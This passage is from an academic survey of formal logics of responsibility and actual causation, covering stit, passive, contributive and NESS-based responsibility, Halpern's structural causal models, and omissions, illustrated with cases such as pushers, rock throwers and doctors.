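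This stricter notion has not become standard, and even Naumov, who supervised Shi's doctoral work, departs from it in an example based on the first death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car. A driver can brake or hand control to the autopilot, which can brake or hand control back, and the driver can then brake or drive on. If nobody brakes and the pedestrian dies, both the driver and the autopilot are counterfactually responsible. Naumov says that only the driver saw to the death, because the driver's last decision made it unavoidable. Under Shi's definition, the driver did not see to it, because at the start the autopilot could still have braked.

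### Can one notion replace the other?

A logic would be simpler if seeing-to-it and counterfactual responsibility were not both needed. Write *Sp* for "the agent is responsible for seeing to it that *p*", in the deliberative sense, and *Cp* for "the agent is counterfactually responsible for *p*". Naumov and Tao prove that, when agents all choose once and at the same time, the first notion is enough to define the second:

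*Cp* is equivalent to *p* ∧ *S*¬*S*¬*p*.

In words, *p* is true, and the agent sees to it that it does not see to it that *p* is false. The formula becomes clearer when we apply the two conditions of deliberative stit to it:

- Whatever the others do, the agent's actual choice must not be one that guarantees that *p* is false. This holds automatically, because the agent made that choice and *p* is true.
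- There must be some possibility in which the agent does guarantee that *p* is false. So the agent must have had a choice that would have prevented *p* whatever the others did, which is what counterfactual responsibility requires.

For example, when Adam and Ben push the heavy car without Carl, Adam's push does not keep the car on the road, but he would have kept it there by waiting. The idea comes from the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, who said that people forbear from doing something if they can do it but don't. The equivalence still holds when agents are unsure of the starting state, provided both notions include matching requirements about what agents know.

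The reverse is impossible. Naumov and Tao's proof compares two games with a single player, Alice, who can be pictured as having three buttons. Button 1 always lights a lamp, and button 3 sometimes does. Button 2 works like button 1 in the first game and like button 3 in the second. Suppose Alice presses button 2 and the lamp lights. She saw to it that the lamp lit in the first game, but was only lucky in the second. Yet any formula that mentions only counterfactual responsibility and her knowledge before she chooses has the same truth value in both games. This is because such formulas depend on which kinds of button Alice had, which are the same in both games, and not on which kind she pressed.

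Shi proves that when agents take turns, neither notion can be defined from the other. The prison case shows why Naumov and Tao's formula stops working. Suppose the Board recommends clemency and the Governor refuses, which makes him counterfactually responsible for Beach's staying in prison. The formula gives that result only if the Governor sees to Beach's release in some possible outcome. By Shi's definition he never does, because he does not have the power to free Beach at the start and gains it only once the Board has agreed. Shi's theorem also rules out every other formula, so a logic for agents who take turns needs both notions.

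### Excuses and "inexcusable" passive responsibility

Passive responsibility is easy to incur through bad luck. The two self-driving cars collide if they make the same choice. If they choose simultaneously and both slow down, each could have avoided the crash by keeping its speed while the other slowed down, so both are passively responsible. But neither could have known this when it chose, and keeping its speed would have been just as risky.

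De Giacomo and colleagues answer this objection by counting only alternatives that the agent had good reason to prefer. They take the idea from the philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees, who in 2012 suggested that the alternative should be one that some standard of rationality recommends or at least permits. The standard that De Giacomo and colleagues choose is dominance. One strategy dominates another for avoiding an outcome if it avoids the outcome in every situation in which the other does. An agent bears inexcusable passive responsibility for an outcome if:

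- the outcome occurred;
- the agent had another strategy that would have prevented it, given what the environment did;
- that strategy dominates the one the agent used.

The alternative is then at least as good whatever the environment does, and strictly better given what the environment actually did. Not knowing what the environment would do doesn't excuse an agent that ignored the alternative, because the agent didn't need that knowledge to see that the alternative was at least as good.

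Their plant-watering robot shows the difference. Suppose the plant needs water exactly once during the day. The robot waters it in the morning, it rains in the evening, and the plant gets water twice. The robot is passively responsible for the failure, because the rain would have been enough if the robot had done nothing. But it has an excuse, because doing nothing would have failed on a dry day and so does not dominate watering in the morning. If the plant instead needs water at least once, and the robot doesn't water it on a dry day, the robot has no excuse, because watering would have worked in any weather.

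Inexcusable passive responsibility is narrower than passive responsibility but broader than counterfactual responsibility. A strategy that prevents the outcome whatever happens dominates every other, so a counterfactually responsible agent never has an excuse. The converse fails when Adam and Ben push the heavy car while Carl waits. If the men choose independently, then whenever Adam could keep the car on the road by pushing, he could also do so by waiting. Waiting would also have worked in this case, where pushing failed. Adam is therefore inexcusably responsible, even though he could not have guaranteed that the car would stay on the road.

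Another advantage of the refined notion is that an agent can always avoid this kind of responsibility. De Giacomo and colleagues call a strategy "best-effort" if no other strategy strictly dominates it, and such a strategy always exists. An agent that follows a best-effort strategy for avoiding an outcome can never bear inexcusable passive responsibility for that outcome. By contrast, each of the two cars risks passive responsibility for a collision whatever it does.

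The test can also be too lenient, because dominance does not account for probability. If the plant needs water exactly once and stands in a desert, a robot that never waters it still has an excuse, since it might have rained. De Giacomo and colleagues deliberately treat every behaviour that satisfies the assumptions about the environment as possible, so the modeller can remove this excuse only by assuming that it will not rain.

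The refinement also fails to hold any of the three men responsible when they all push. Waiting dominates pushing for each of them, so each made the worse choice. But the definition also requires that waiting would have prevented the fall, and it would not have, because the other two would still have pushed.

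## Third view: responsible for being a needed part of what sufficed

The first view requires an agent's action to be sufficient for the outcome and the second requires it to be necessary, so under both views none of the three men is responsible when they all push the heavy car. The third view combines these ideas. Under it, an agent is responsible if the agent's action was a needed part of a group of actions that was enough for the outcome. Ben's and Carl's pushes were enough together, but Ben's alone would not have been, so Carl is responsible.

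### The but-for test

The idea comes from law, where courts have to decide whether a defendant's conduct caused an injury. They often use the but-for test, under which conduct causes an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred without it. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, point out that one of David Hume's two definitions of a cause from 1748 already has this form.

The test resembles passive responsibility, because both vary one agent's action while holding everyone else's fixed. They can give different results when the agent had more than two options. Passive responsibility requires that at least one alternative would have avoided the outcome, whereas Canavotto's formal version of the but-for test requires that every alternative would have. Suppose Adam and Ben push the heavy car over by themselves, and Adam could also have moved it by leaning his back against it. Adam is passively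 responsible because waiting would have saved the car, but his push fails Canavotto's test because leaning would not have saved it. The modeller can avoid this result by counting leaning as "pushing" too.

Overdetermination is a more serious problem. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, describe three walkers who together lift a tree trunk off a trapped jogger, although any two of them would have been enough. By the but-for test, none of them contributed to the rescue, so the test can deny people credit as well as excuse them from blame.

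### The NESS test

The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a solution in 1985. As *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* explains, he built on work by the legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré and the philosopher J. L. Mackie. His test is called NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A condition is a cause of an outcome if there is a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome such that:

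- the condition belongs to the set;
- every condition in the set actually obtained;
- the set would not be sufficient without the condition.

On this view, an action needs to be necessary only relative to a set of actions that was enough for the outcome. Carl's push was not necessary for the fall, but it was a necessary part of the set made up of his push and Ben's, because Ben's push alone would not have been enough.

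Wright and Puppe trace this approach to John Stuart Mill, who argued in 1843 that a single event rarely suffices for an effect and that a whole set of conditions is usually needed. They regard the but-for test as a corollary of the broader test, but the but-for test works only when there is no overdetermination. Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, reports that academics generally accept the NESS analysis, as do a growing number of the courts that learn of it.

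Braham and van Hees (2012) apply the test to games. A game lists the players, their strategies and the outcome of every combination of strategies. A player makes a causal contribution to an outcome if some group's strategies sufficed for it and would not have sufficed without that player's. Their other two conditions for moral responsibility are that the player chose autonomously and had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise.

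### Contributive responsibility

Parker and colleagues adapt this condition to plans and call it contributive responsibility. An agent *i* is contributively responsible for an outcome if:

- the outcome occurred;
- *i* belongs to a coalition *J* whose actions sufficed for the outcome;
- the actions of *J* without *i* did not suffice.

In stit notation, [*J*]*p* is true and [*J* − *i*]*p* is false for some coalition *J* that contains *i*.

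Active and passive responsibility are the two extreme cases. If *J* is the agent alone, the agent's own actions must have sufficed and the outcome must have been avoidable, which is active responsibility. If *J* is the coalition of all agents, the agent must have been able to prevent the outcome given what everyone else did, which is passive responsibility. An agent who is actively or passively responsible is therefore also contributively responsible. The three pushers are responsible only because of coalitions that have more than one member but do not include every agent.

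| Coalition *J* containing Carl | Do its actions suffice for the fall? | Do they suffice without Carl? |
|---|---|---|
| Carl | no | no |
| Adam and Carl | yes | no |
| Ben and Carl | yes | no |
| Adam, Ben and Carl | yes | yes |

Carl needs only one row with "yes" followed by "no", and he has two. By the same reasoning, Adam and Ben are also responsible.

Equivalently, an agent is contributively responsible exactly when it belongs to a minimal coalition, meaning one whose actions suffice for the outcome but would not if any member left. If Carl belongs to one, he meets the definition directly. Conversely, suppose that the actions of *J* suffice but those of *J* without Carl do not. Removing members from *J* one at a time, for as long as the rest still suffice, leaves a minimal coalition. Carl must be in it. Otherwise *J* without Carl would contain a sufficient coalition and so would also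 suffice, because adding members to a sufficient coalition never makes it insufficient.

This solves the first view's problem with idle members. Dan, who stands by while the others push, belongs to no minimal coalition, so he is not responsible.

The definition also gives plausible answers in the river case, where company A dumps 100 kilograms of a pollutant and company B dumps 60.

| Amount that kills the fish | Minimal coalitions | Contributively responsible |
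|---|---|---|
| 120 kg | A and B together | both companies |
| 80 kg | A alone | A |
| 50 kg | A alone, and B alone | both companies |

The middle row is the most debatable. Wright's test applies to conditions, and the condition "A dumped at least 20 kilograms" was true. Together with B's 60 kilograms, that was enough to kill the fish, but it would not have been enough without B. On this reading, B is also a cause. The version for games and plans does not identify B as a cause because it treats everything A did as a single unit.

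### Strategies that did nothing

The NESS test can misidentify causes when agents follow conditional strategies. In another example from Braham and van Hees, one assassin can poison a victim in the morning, and another plans to shoot the victim in the afternoon only if there is no sign of poison. The first assassin uses the poison, so the second does nothing. Yet the second assassin's strategy suffices for the death by itself, because the victim dies whatever the first assassin does. The test therefore counts the second assassin as a cause.

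Braham and van Hees accept that this is wrong and recommend applying the test to the moves the players actually made. The plans of Parker and colleagues have this effect, because the second assassin's plan was to wait, and no coalition needed his waiting in order to suffice.

*Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) criticizes the version for games more broadly. Strategies in these games determine the outcome with no intermediate events, so the games cannot represent a cause that works through a chain of other causes. The paper instead uses structural causal models, which include the intermediate steps.

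### Every avoidable outcome has a contributor

Parker and colleagues prove that contributive responsibility is "complete", meaning that if an outcome occurs, either it was inevitable or at least one agent is contributively responsible for it.

If an outcome occurred and some other joint plan would have avoided it, at least one agent is contributively responsible for it. The actions of all the agents together suffice for the outcome, because they determine the entire history. The empty coalition does not suffice, because the outcome was avoidable. So if we remove agents from the full coalition one at a time until nobody is left, at some step a coalition that suffices must become one that does not. The agent removed at that step is contributively responsible, because it belonged to a coalition whose actions sufficed and would not have sufficed without it.

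In the car case, removing Adam first leaves Ben and Carl, whose pushes are enough. Removing Ben next leaves only Carl, whose push is not enough, so Ben is responsible. Under a different order, Adam or Carl can be responsible instead. Every contributor is responsible under some order, since one can first remove everyone outside a minimal coalition containing that agent, then remove the agent.

The theorem rules out what Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, call a responsibility void, but only for this causal notion of responsibility. If responsibility also requires something further, such as knowledge or a reasonable alternative, it can still happen that nobody is responsible.

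The proof also assumes that the agents' actions together determine the outcome. If a gust of wind might hold the car back, even three pushes do not suffice for the fall, so the proof does not apply. The modeller can restore the theorem by treating the wind as another agent, but then the wind may be the only contributor.

Contributive responsibility is also harder to check than the earlier kinds, because the actions to hold fixed depend on the coalition, and an agent in a group of *n* belongs to 2ⁿ⁻¹ coalitions. Carl belongs to four, but each member of a group of thirty belongs to more than 500 million. Parker and colleagues show that the problem is in the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ, which here means that a computer could solve it by guessing the right coalition and then answering questions as hard as NP problems.

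### Too many contributors

The third view can hold too many people responsible, especially when it counts omissions. Suppose someone promises to water a neighbour's plant but doesn't, and it dies. The Queen of England did not water it either, and it would have lived if she had. By the NESS test, her omission is as much a cause as the broken promise. Braham and van Hees, who take this example from the philosopher Helen Beebee, respond that the Queen is not a player in the relevant game. They accept that choosing the players partly reflects prior moral expectations, and say the modeller should justify the choice carefully.

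Someone at the scene, such as the bystander in Canavotto's shooting example, is harder to leave out. Alice shoots a man dead, and Beth, who could have saved him by hitting Alice's arm, is too frightened to move. The man dies only if Alice shoots and Beth stands still.

Under stit, Alice is not responsible, because Beth could have deflected the shot. Under the but-for test, both women are causes, because the victim would have lived if either had acted differently. The NESS test gives the same result, because the only minimal sufficient set consists of Alice's shooting and Beth's standing still. Most people would say that Alice killed the victim and Beth did not.

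No definition that uses only the table of joint actions and outcomes can give this answer. For Alice and Beth, as for Adam and Ben with the heavy car, one combination of actions out of four leads to the outcome. If we relabel Alice's shooting and Beth's standing still as pushes, the two tables are identical, so such a definition must treat Alice and Beth alike if it treats Adam and Ben alike.

### Actions that oppose other actions

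With Alexandru Baltag and Sonja Smets, Canavotto developed a logic that adds two kinds of information to stit. One is a set of action types, which are labels such as "Alice shoots" that can apply on many occasions. Standard stit represents actions only as unnamed cells of histories. A label describes what an agent is in the process of doing, so someone can be closing a shop without managing to close it.

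The other addition is a relation of opposing. One action opposes another if people would generally take it to interfere with the other. On a narrow staircase, one person's coming down opposes another's going up. Hitting Alice's arm opposes her shooting. The relation must satisfy two conditions:

- no action opposes itself;
- an action that opposes part of a group's action also opposes the whole.

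Opposition need not be mutual. Shooting at someone opposes that person's skipping rope, but skipping rope does not oppose the shooting.

An action is unopposed if the agent performs it and nobody performs an action that opposes it. The expected results of an action are whatever comes next in every possible history in which the action is unopposed. As a formula, *p* is an expected result of action *a* if

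□(*a* is unopposed → *p* is true next).

Canavotto illustrates this with a shopkeeper who is trying to close her shop when a customer grabs her and another man enters through the open door. Closing the door would oppose the man's entering, so his entering is unopposed only if she leaves the door open. He gets inside in every history in which his entering is unopposed, so his presence in the shop is an expected result of his action.

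With these expected results, Canavotto defines three kinds of causal responsibility. All three require that the outcome occurs and was not already settled.

| Kind of responsibility | Further conditions |
|---|---|
| potential | the outcome is an expected result of the agent's action |
| strong | the same, and the action passes the but-for test and was not the agent's only option |
| plain | the same as for potential responsibility, and the action passes the NESS test and was not the agent's only option |

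Strong and plain responsibility differ when there is overdetermination. If two gunmen fire at the same moment and each shot is enough to kill, both are plainly responsible but neither is strongly responsible. Potential responsibility can also apply without the other two. Suppose a second gunman fires at Alice's victim, but a woman runs into the path of the bullet and it hits her instead. The second gunman is only potentially responsible for the victim's death. Canavotto compares this to the law, under which the gunman could be charged with the attempted murder of the victim but not with homicide.

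The new operators extend stit. If nothing can oppose an agent's action, an agent who is potentially responsible for an outcome also deliberatively sees to it. Canavotto gives a complete set of axioms for the logic.

### The verdict on Alice and Beth

Beth's blow opposes Alice's shot, so the shot is unopposed only if Beth stands still. The victim dies in that history, so his death is an expected result of Alice's shooting. Nothing opposes Beth's standing still, so we must consider both histories in which she does it. In one of them Alice doesn't shoot and the victim lives, which means his death is not an expected result of Beth's standing still.

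| Test for the victim's death | Alice | Beth |
|---|---|---|
| deliberatively sees to it | no | no |
| but-for test | yes | yes |
| NESS test | yes | yes |
| expected result of her action | yes | no |
| potential, strong and plain responsibility | yes | no |

One could object that, because Alice was shooting, Beth should have expected the victim to die if she did nothing. Canavotto replies that expected results depend on everything the others could have done, not only on what they did. But she acknowledges that the verdict changes in a model where Alice can only shoot. Beth is then responsible, and Alice is neither strongly nor plainly responsible. Canavotto thinks Beth may well be causally responsible in this case, which would not by itself make her blameworthy. To judge Alice, we would need to know how she came to have no choice, but the logic covers only single-step actions.

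Wright would treat Beth differently, because in *Causation (Contribution) and the “No Worse Off” Limitation on Liability* omissions usually contribute to a result through the failure of a process that would have prevented it. On this account, Beth contributed to the death by standing still, and whether she is legally responsible is a separate question. Canavotto compares the expected-result condition to the lawyer's notion of a "legal cause", roughly something that played a substantial part in the outcome. Wright and Puppe argue that lawyers should not use causal language for this notion, because doing so mixes a question of fact with a judgement about who should be liable.

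The expected-result condition also clears some people who seem responsible. The man could not have got in without the help of the customer who grabbed the shopkeeper, but he might have gone home, so his getting in is not an expected result of the customer's action. Similarly, one man's push is not expected to move the heavy car, so none of the three pushers is individually responsible in any of Canavotto's senses, although each pair is plainly responsible. The condition that clears Beth therefore brings back the gap that contributive responsibility had closed.

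### Who decides what opposes what?

The results depend heavily on which actions the modeller says oppose which. If we remove the statement that hitting Alice's arm opposes her shooting, her shot no longer has the victim's death as an expected result, and neither woman is responsible. If we keep it and add that Alice's holding her fire opposes Beth's standing still, then Beth's standing still is unopposed only when Alice shoots, and Beth is responsible too. The addition is absurd, but it satisfies both formal conditions on opposing, so only the modeller's common sense rules it out.

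Canavotto accepts that people may disagree about what opposes what, but calls this "not a limit but a feature". In her view, it separates constructing a causal account of what happened from justifying that account. She compares it to causal modelling, where people can agree on the definition of a cause and still disagree about which model best describes the world. Judges and juries have similar disagreements.

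This is a fair defence of leaving some decisions to the modeller, since every account in this field requires someone to choose the agents, the actions and the outcome. But opposition is harder to check than most of these choices. An investigator can test whether two pushes move a car, but evidence about which combinations of actions lead to which outcomes cannot settle what opposes what, because the tables for Alice and Beth and for Adam and Ben have the same pattern.

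Canavotto suggests, but leaves for future work, an analysis that defines opposition by the goals of actions. For example, one action might oppose another if achieving the first's goal makes achieving the second's less likely. This might also help with the pushers. If the goal of Ben's and Carl's waiting is to keep the car on the road, each man's waiting would oppose Adam's push. Adam's push would then be unopposed only when all three men push, so the fall would be its expected result and he would be plainly responsible. Beth would still be cleared as long as her standing still had no goal that Alice could frustrate by not shooting.

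## Fourth view: responsible for what your action actually caused

Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters the bottle. Most people would say that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy did not, but none of the first three views leads to this conclusion. Both throwers are actively and contributively responsible because each throw was enough to break the bottle, and neither is passively responsible because neither throw was necessary.

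On the fourth view, an agent is responsible for an outcome only if its action actually caused that outcome, so an investigator has to trace how the outcome came about. The first three views depend only on the agents' options and the results of those options, which are the same for Suzy and Billy. Suzy and Billy differ only in what happened between the throws and the shattering.

Philosophers call this kind of case preemption, because one action causes the outcome before a second action, which would also have caused it, can take effect. The but-for test fails here, as it does in overdetermination, because Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle if Suzy had not thrown. But the two problems need different solutions, since all three men who push the heavy car seem to have helped cause its fall, while only Suzy broke the bottle.

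### Variables, equations and interventions

The best-known definitions of actual causation use structural causal models, which consist of variables and equations. Some variables get their values from outside the model, such as whatever makes Suzy decide to throw. Each of the others has an equation that sets its value based on other variables. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, compares these equations to assignments in a computer program because they work in only one direction. In a model of a forest fire, an equation can set "fire" to 1 whenever "lightning" is 1, but starting a fire by other means does not produce lightning.

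Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, models the bottle with five variables, each of which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Two of them record whether Suzy and Billy throw. The other three have these equations:

- Suzy's rock hits if Suzy throws;
- Billy's rock hits if Billy throws and Suzy's rock does not hit;
- the bottle shatters if either rock hits.

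An intervention replaces the equation for one variable with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged. To find out what would have happened if Suzy had not thrown, we set "Suzy throws" to 0 and work through the equations in order. Suzy's rock does not hit, so Billy's does, and the bottle still shatters. The equations always have exactly one solution as long as no variable depends on itself through a loop.

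### Halpern's definition of an actual cause

Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl published a definition of actual cause in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern's 2015 version is simpler. A set of events *X* is an actual cause of an outcome if:

- the events in *X* and the outcome all happened;
- the outcome would not have occurred if the variables in *X* had taken other values while some set *W* of other variables kept their actual values;
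- no smaller part of *X* meets the first two conditions.

In symbols, the second condition is [*X* ← *x*′, *W* ← *w*]¬*p*, where *p* is the outcome, *x*′ is some alternative setting of *X*, and *w* gives the actual values of *W*. When *W* is empty, this condition is the but-for test. The third condition excludes causes with irrelevant parts. Without it, if dropping a cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also be a cause.

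The table applies the second condition to the bottle.

| Case | Suzy throws | Billy throws | Suzy's rock hits | Billy's rock hits | Bottle shatters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| what happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suzy does not throw | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Suzy does not throw, and "Billy's rock hits" stays at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Billy does not throw | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The third case makes Suzy's throw a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because Suzy's rock still hits if he does not throw, whichever variables we hold at their actual values. Halpern allows only actual values because people defend the claim that Suzy broke the bottle by pointing to what happened, namely that her rock hit it and Billy's didn't.

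The result is different when all three men push the heavy car, because the outcome is overdetermined. Changing one push makes no difference, but changing any two saves the car. Each pair of pushes is therefore a cause, and each single push is only part of a cause. Halpern notes that what people ordinarily call a cause is often only part of a cause under his definition, so an account of responsibility based on that definition must also count parts of causes.

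### Objections to the definition

The answer about Suzy depends on the model having variables for whose rock hits. If the model includes only the two throws and the shattering, Suzy and Billy are interchangeable. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2011) concludes that a model of preemption needs a variable whose value depends on which candidate was the real cause. It compares this variable to evidence in court, such as the side on which a bullet entered the body, which can show who fired it.

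A more basic objection concerns the third case in the table, in which Billy throws accurately and nothing is in the way, but his rock does not hit. Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022), in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, object that an inquiry into facts should not rely on a situation that contradicts the model's own equations. They quote Halpern's admission that here "I am sort of violating the way the world works". One could reply that the third case isolates the path from Suzy's throw to the bottle by leaving out a path that was never completed, and does not describe something that might have happened.

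Sarmiento and colleagues avoid the problem by applying the NESS test to a record of events and the changes each one actually made. In their example, wastewater from either of two factories is enough to leave a village without drinking water. If one factory starts production first, the lake is already too polluted when the second factory's waste arrives. The second discharge then makes no relevant change, so only the first factory's production is a cause. If both start at once, both are causes.

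Holding variables fixed can also give the wrong answer. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2013) describes two bodyguards who want to look as if they have foiled a poisoning. One puts an antidote in a drink, and the other adds poison only after seeing that the antidote is in. The victim survives. If we hold the poison fixed, the victim would have died without the antidote, so the antidote counts as a cause of survival. But without the antidote, the second bodyguard would not have added the poison. The definition gives the right answer for an assassin who poisons a drink that a backup would otherwise have poisoned, yet the equations for that case have the same structure. A definition that uses only the equations therefore can't separate the two cases, just as one that uses only the table of joint actions can't separate Alice from Beth.

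### Causes among simultaneous moves

Karimian's thesis, *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution in Situation Calculus* (2025), reports that researchers have criticised structural models for being unable to express enough about actions. Several have instead defined causes directly in logics of action, but their histories contained only one action at a time. Karimian and colleagues extend this work to agents who move simultaneously. Their method works backwards from the outcome:

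1. Find the round in which the outcome became true and after which it stayed true.
2. Replace moves in that round with "wait", a move that has no effects, for as long as the remaining moves still suffice for the outcome. This leaves a minimal set of moves, and there may be more than one such set.
3. Find what made that set of moves possible and effective, by applying the first two steps to the earlier rounds. Repeat until nothing earlier contributed.

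The result is one or more causal chains. In this version of the bottle example, Suzy has small stones and needs two throws to break the bottle, while Billy has a large stone and needs only one. Each must pick up stones before throwing.

| Round | Suzy | Billy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | picks up two stones | does something else |
| 2 | throws | picks up his stone |
| 3 | does something else | does something else |
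| 4 | throws | throws |

The bottle breaks in round 4. Either throw in that round would have been enough, so there are two minimal sets and two chains. Suzy's second throw broke the bottle only because she had thrown once before, and she could throw only because she had picked up stones. Her chain therefore contains her moves in rounds 1, 2 and 4, while Billy's contains his moves in rounds 2 and 4.

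In a second version, both pick up stones in round 1, Suzy throws in rounds 2 and 3, and Billy throws in round 4. The bottle breaks in round 3, so Billy's throw comes too late to be in any chain. He is still actively and contributively responsible for the bottle ending up broken, because his plan would have broken it whatever Suzy did. The method doesn't require supposing that an accurate throw misses. But it can't separate moves within a round, so if Suzy's stone arrives slightly before Billy's in round 4, the modeller has to split the round in two.

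Both this method and Halpern's definition pick out pairs of men in the car case, but for different reasons. Halpern's causes are minimal sets of actions that someone would have to change to avoid the outcome, while Karimian and colleagues look for minimal sets of actions that were enough to produce it. If a candidate needs six of ten votes and gets seven, any two of the seven votes form a cause by Halpern's definition, because changing both would leave only five. By Karimian and colleagues' method, any six of the seven votes form a cause, because six are enough to win.

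### Causal, strategic and combined responsibility

Karimian and colleagues call a coalition causally responsible for an outcome if every member contributed a move other than waiting to the same complete chain. In the first version of the bottle example, Suzy and Billy are each causally responsible, but not as a pair, because they share no chain. When three men push the heavy car, each man and each pair is causally responsible, but the three together are not.

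They also extend active and passive responsibility, which they call strategic, to coalitions. For passive responsibility, they hold the other agents' strategies fixed. Combined responsibility requires both causal and passive responsibility.

An attempted murder shows how the notions differ. Two killers each put half a lethal dose of poison in the same drink. In the next round, a waiter serves it to the victim. If the waiter had not, the second killer would have served it one round later. A guard could step in but does nothing.

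| Coalition | Causally responsible | Passively responsible | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| the two killers | yes | yes | yes |
| the waiter | yes | no | no |
| the guard | no | yes | no |

The killers' poison and the waiter's serving are part of one causal chain. The guard made no move in that chain but could have prevented the attempt. The waiter could not have prevented it, because the second killer's strategy was to serve the drink if nobody else did.

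Karimian and colleagues say that this result fits the waiter's role as an innocent bystander, but it depends on the second killer's backup plan, while her innocence presumably depends on her not knowing about the poison. Without the backup plan, she would meet the combined definition while knowing just as little. If the plan were in place and she knowingly and gladly served the poison, she still would not meet the definition. The result also depends on holding the others' strategies fixed. If we hold their actions fixed instead, as Parker and colleagues do, the waiter is passively responsible too, because the second killer never actually served the drink. Karimian and colleagues leave knowledge and intention to future work.

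### Failed team plans

Structural models can also help to explain why a joint project failed. In a team plan, each task has an assigned agent, and some tasks must come before others. Alechina, Halpern and Logan (2017), in *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans*, translate such plans into equations with three main variables for each task:

- the task is enabled if the tasks that prepare for it have been done and nothing has undone their effects;
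- the agent intends to do the task or does not;
- the agent performs the task if it is enabled and the agent intends to do it.

They then apply Halpern's definition to the failure of the plan, but count only causes that consist of missing intentions. This avoids blaming an agent for not completing a task that someone else's failure made impossible.

Suppose one contractor has to lay cables for traffic signals and a second then has to surface the road. If the first lays the cables and the second never turns up, the cause of the failure is that the second did not intend to do the work. Now suppose the second contractor also has to prepare the site before the cables can go in, and no task gets done. The cause then depends on whether the first contractor intended to lay the cables, which nobody can observe because the task was never possible. If the first contractor did intend to, the cause is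 the second contractor's two missing intentions. If not, the cause is all three missing intentions together.

Alechina and colleagues suggest assuming that agents were willing unless there is evidence against it, which clears the first contractor. They also assign probabilities to the two possibilities and calculate degrees of responsibility and blame, using definitions by Halpern and Hana Chockler. The model assumes that agents can do their tasks, so a contractor whose lorry broke down would wrongly count as unwilling.

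Causes are easier to compute in these models than in general, because doing one more task as planned never makes another task fail. Checking whether a given set of missing intentions is a cause takes polynomial time. Deciding whether one missing intention is part of some cause is NP-complete, but it also takes polynomial time if each task can be enabled in only one way.

### When a doctor does nothing

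A missing intention in a team plan is an omission, and the accounts disagree most clearly about omissions. Suppose a patient has a mild illness that any doctor could cure on Monday with medicine. No doctor gives him any, and he is still sick on Tuesday. The table shows who is responsible if the hospital has one doctor, and who is responsible if it has a hundred but the patient is on only one doctor's list.

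| Account | One doctor | A hundred doctors |
|---|---|---|
| active responsibility | the doctor | no individual |
| passive or counterfactual responsibility | the doctor | all hundred |
| contributive responsibility | the doctor | all hundred |
| Halpern's definition, without defaults | the doctor | all hundred |
| causal responsibility in Karimian and colleagues | nobody | nobody |

None of these accounts singles out the doctor who forgot her patient. With a hundred doctors, no single doctor's inaction guaranteed that the patient would stay sick, since another could have treated the patient. But every doctor could have prevented that outcome, and the patient would stay sick only if all hundred did nothing.

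Structural models treat omissions the same way as actions. Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, use a variable for whether the doctor treats the patient on Monday, and the value 0 (no treatment) can be a cause just as the value 1 can. Karimian and colleagues rule out omissions as causes by counting only moves other than waiting. The modeller then has to decide what counts as doing nothing, which is not always obvious. In an example from *Graded Causation and Defaults*, an action hero survives poison gas by holding her breath, which could be an action or merely the absence of breathing.

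A structural model can single out the forgetful doctor only if it includes information about what normally happens. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008), Halpern proposes the default that doctors normally treat the patients assigned to them and no others. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* turns this default into a ranking of situations, with higher numbers for less normal ones.

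| Situation | Rank |
|---|---|
| no doctor has the patient, and none treats him | 0 |
| one doctor has the patient and treats him | 1 |
| one doctor has the patient, and nobody treats him (what happened) | 2 |
| one doctor has the patient, and a different doctor treats him | 3 |

The definition of a cause then also requires the alternative situation to be at least as normal as what happened. The situation in which the forgetful doctor treats her patient has rank 1, so her omission is a cause. The situations in which one of the other ninety-nine doctors treats him have rank 3, so their omissions are not causes.

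*Graded Causation and Defaults* shows that different rankings give different theories of omission, using the example of flowers that die in hot weather because a neighbour does not water them.

| Position on omissions | How normal is it for the neighbour to water the flowers? |
|---|---|
| they are never causes | less normal than not watering them |
| they are causes of a secondary kind | at least as normal as not watering them, but much less normal than cool weather |
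| they are always causes | about as normal as cool weather |
| it depends on what the agent was supposed to do | normal only if, for example, the neighbour had promised |

This flexibility is also a weakness. Halpern and Hitchcock admit that a modeller can reject any causal claim by ranking what happened as more normal than the alternatives that would support it. They reply that people can argue rationally about a ranking by appealing to statistics, laws, promises and institutional policies.

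Experiments suggest that people's causal judgements depend on such norms. Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser described a professor and an administrative assistant who each take a pen from a receptionist's desk, leaving none for an important message. Only assistants were allowed to take pens. On a scale from −3 to 3, people gave an average of 2.2 to the claim that the professor caused the problem and −1.2 to the claim that the assistant did. When other researchers repeated the experiment, the difference was smaller but still statistically significant.

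These results describe how people use the word "cause", but they don't settle whether a formal definition should follow that usage. Sarmiento and colleagues follow Wright in separating causation from judgements about wrongful conduct. On this approach, all hundred doctors can be causes, and a duty to treat the patient then singles out one of them. A team plan, by contrast, includes the duty from the start. If only one doctor has the task of treating the patient, the model has no variable for whether the others intend to treat him, so only her omission can be a cause.

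Karimian and colleagues suggest adding a logic of obligations to their account, so that a daycare worker could bear more responsibility for a muddy child than other bystanders do. Adding a duty would not make the forgetful doctor causally responsible, because she made no move, so the duty would have to narrow down passive responsibility instead. Their combined notion would not help, because it requires the causal responsibility she lacks.

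## Agentive responsibility: what the agent must know

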